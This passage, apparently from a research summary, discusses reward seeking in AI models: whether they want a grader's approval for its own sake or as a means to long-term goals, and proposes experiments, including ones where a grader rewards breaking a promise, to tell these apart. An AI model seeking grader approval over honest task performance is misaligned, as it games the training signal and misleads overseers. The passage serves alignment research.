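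Højmark and colleagues say their definition covers both models that want the grader's approval for its own sake and models that want it as a means to something else. In *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, members of the team write that current models probably mostly want approval for its own sake, but that all their results fit either motive. To tell the two apart, they propose changing a model's beliefs about whether graders have power over its long-term goals. A model that tried to please only graders it believed had such power would probably be seeking approval as a means.

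A similar experiment could test the model's time horizon. Both copies would read documents saying that the grader rewards breaking the promise, but one copy's documents would add that breaking it lowers the model's reward in later episodes. If the model optimised only for reward in the current episode, both copies should break the promise equally often. If the copy that read about the later loss broke it less often, the model might be optimising for later reward, though the extra documents could also have made breaking promises seem worse in itself. A control could test for this second explanation by describing an equal later loss for an unrelated model.
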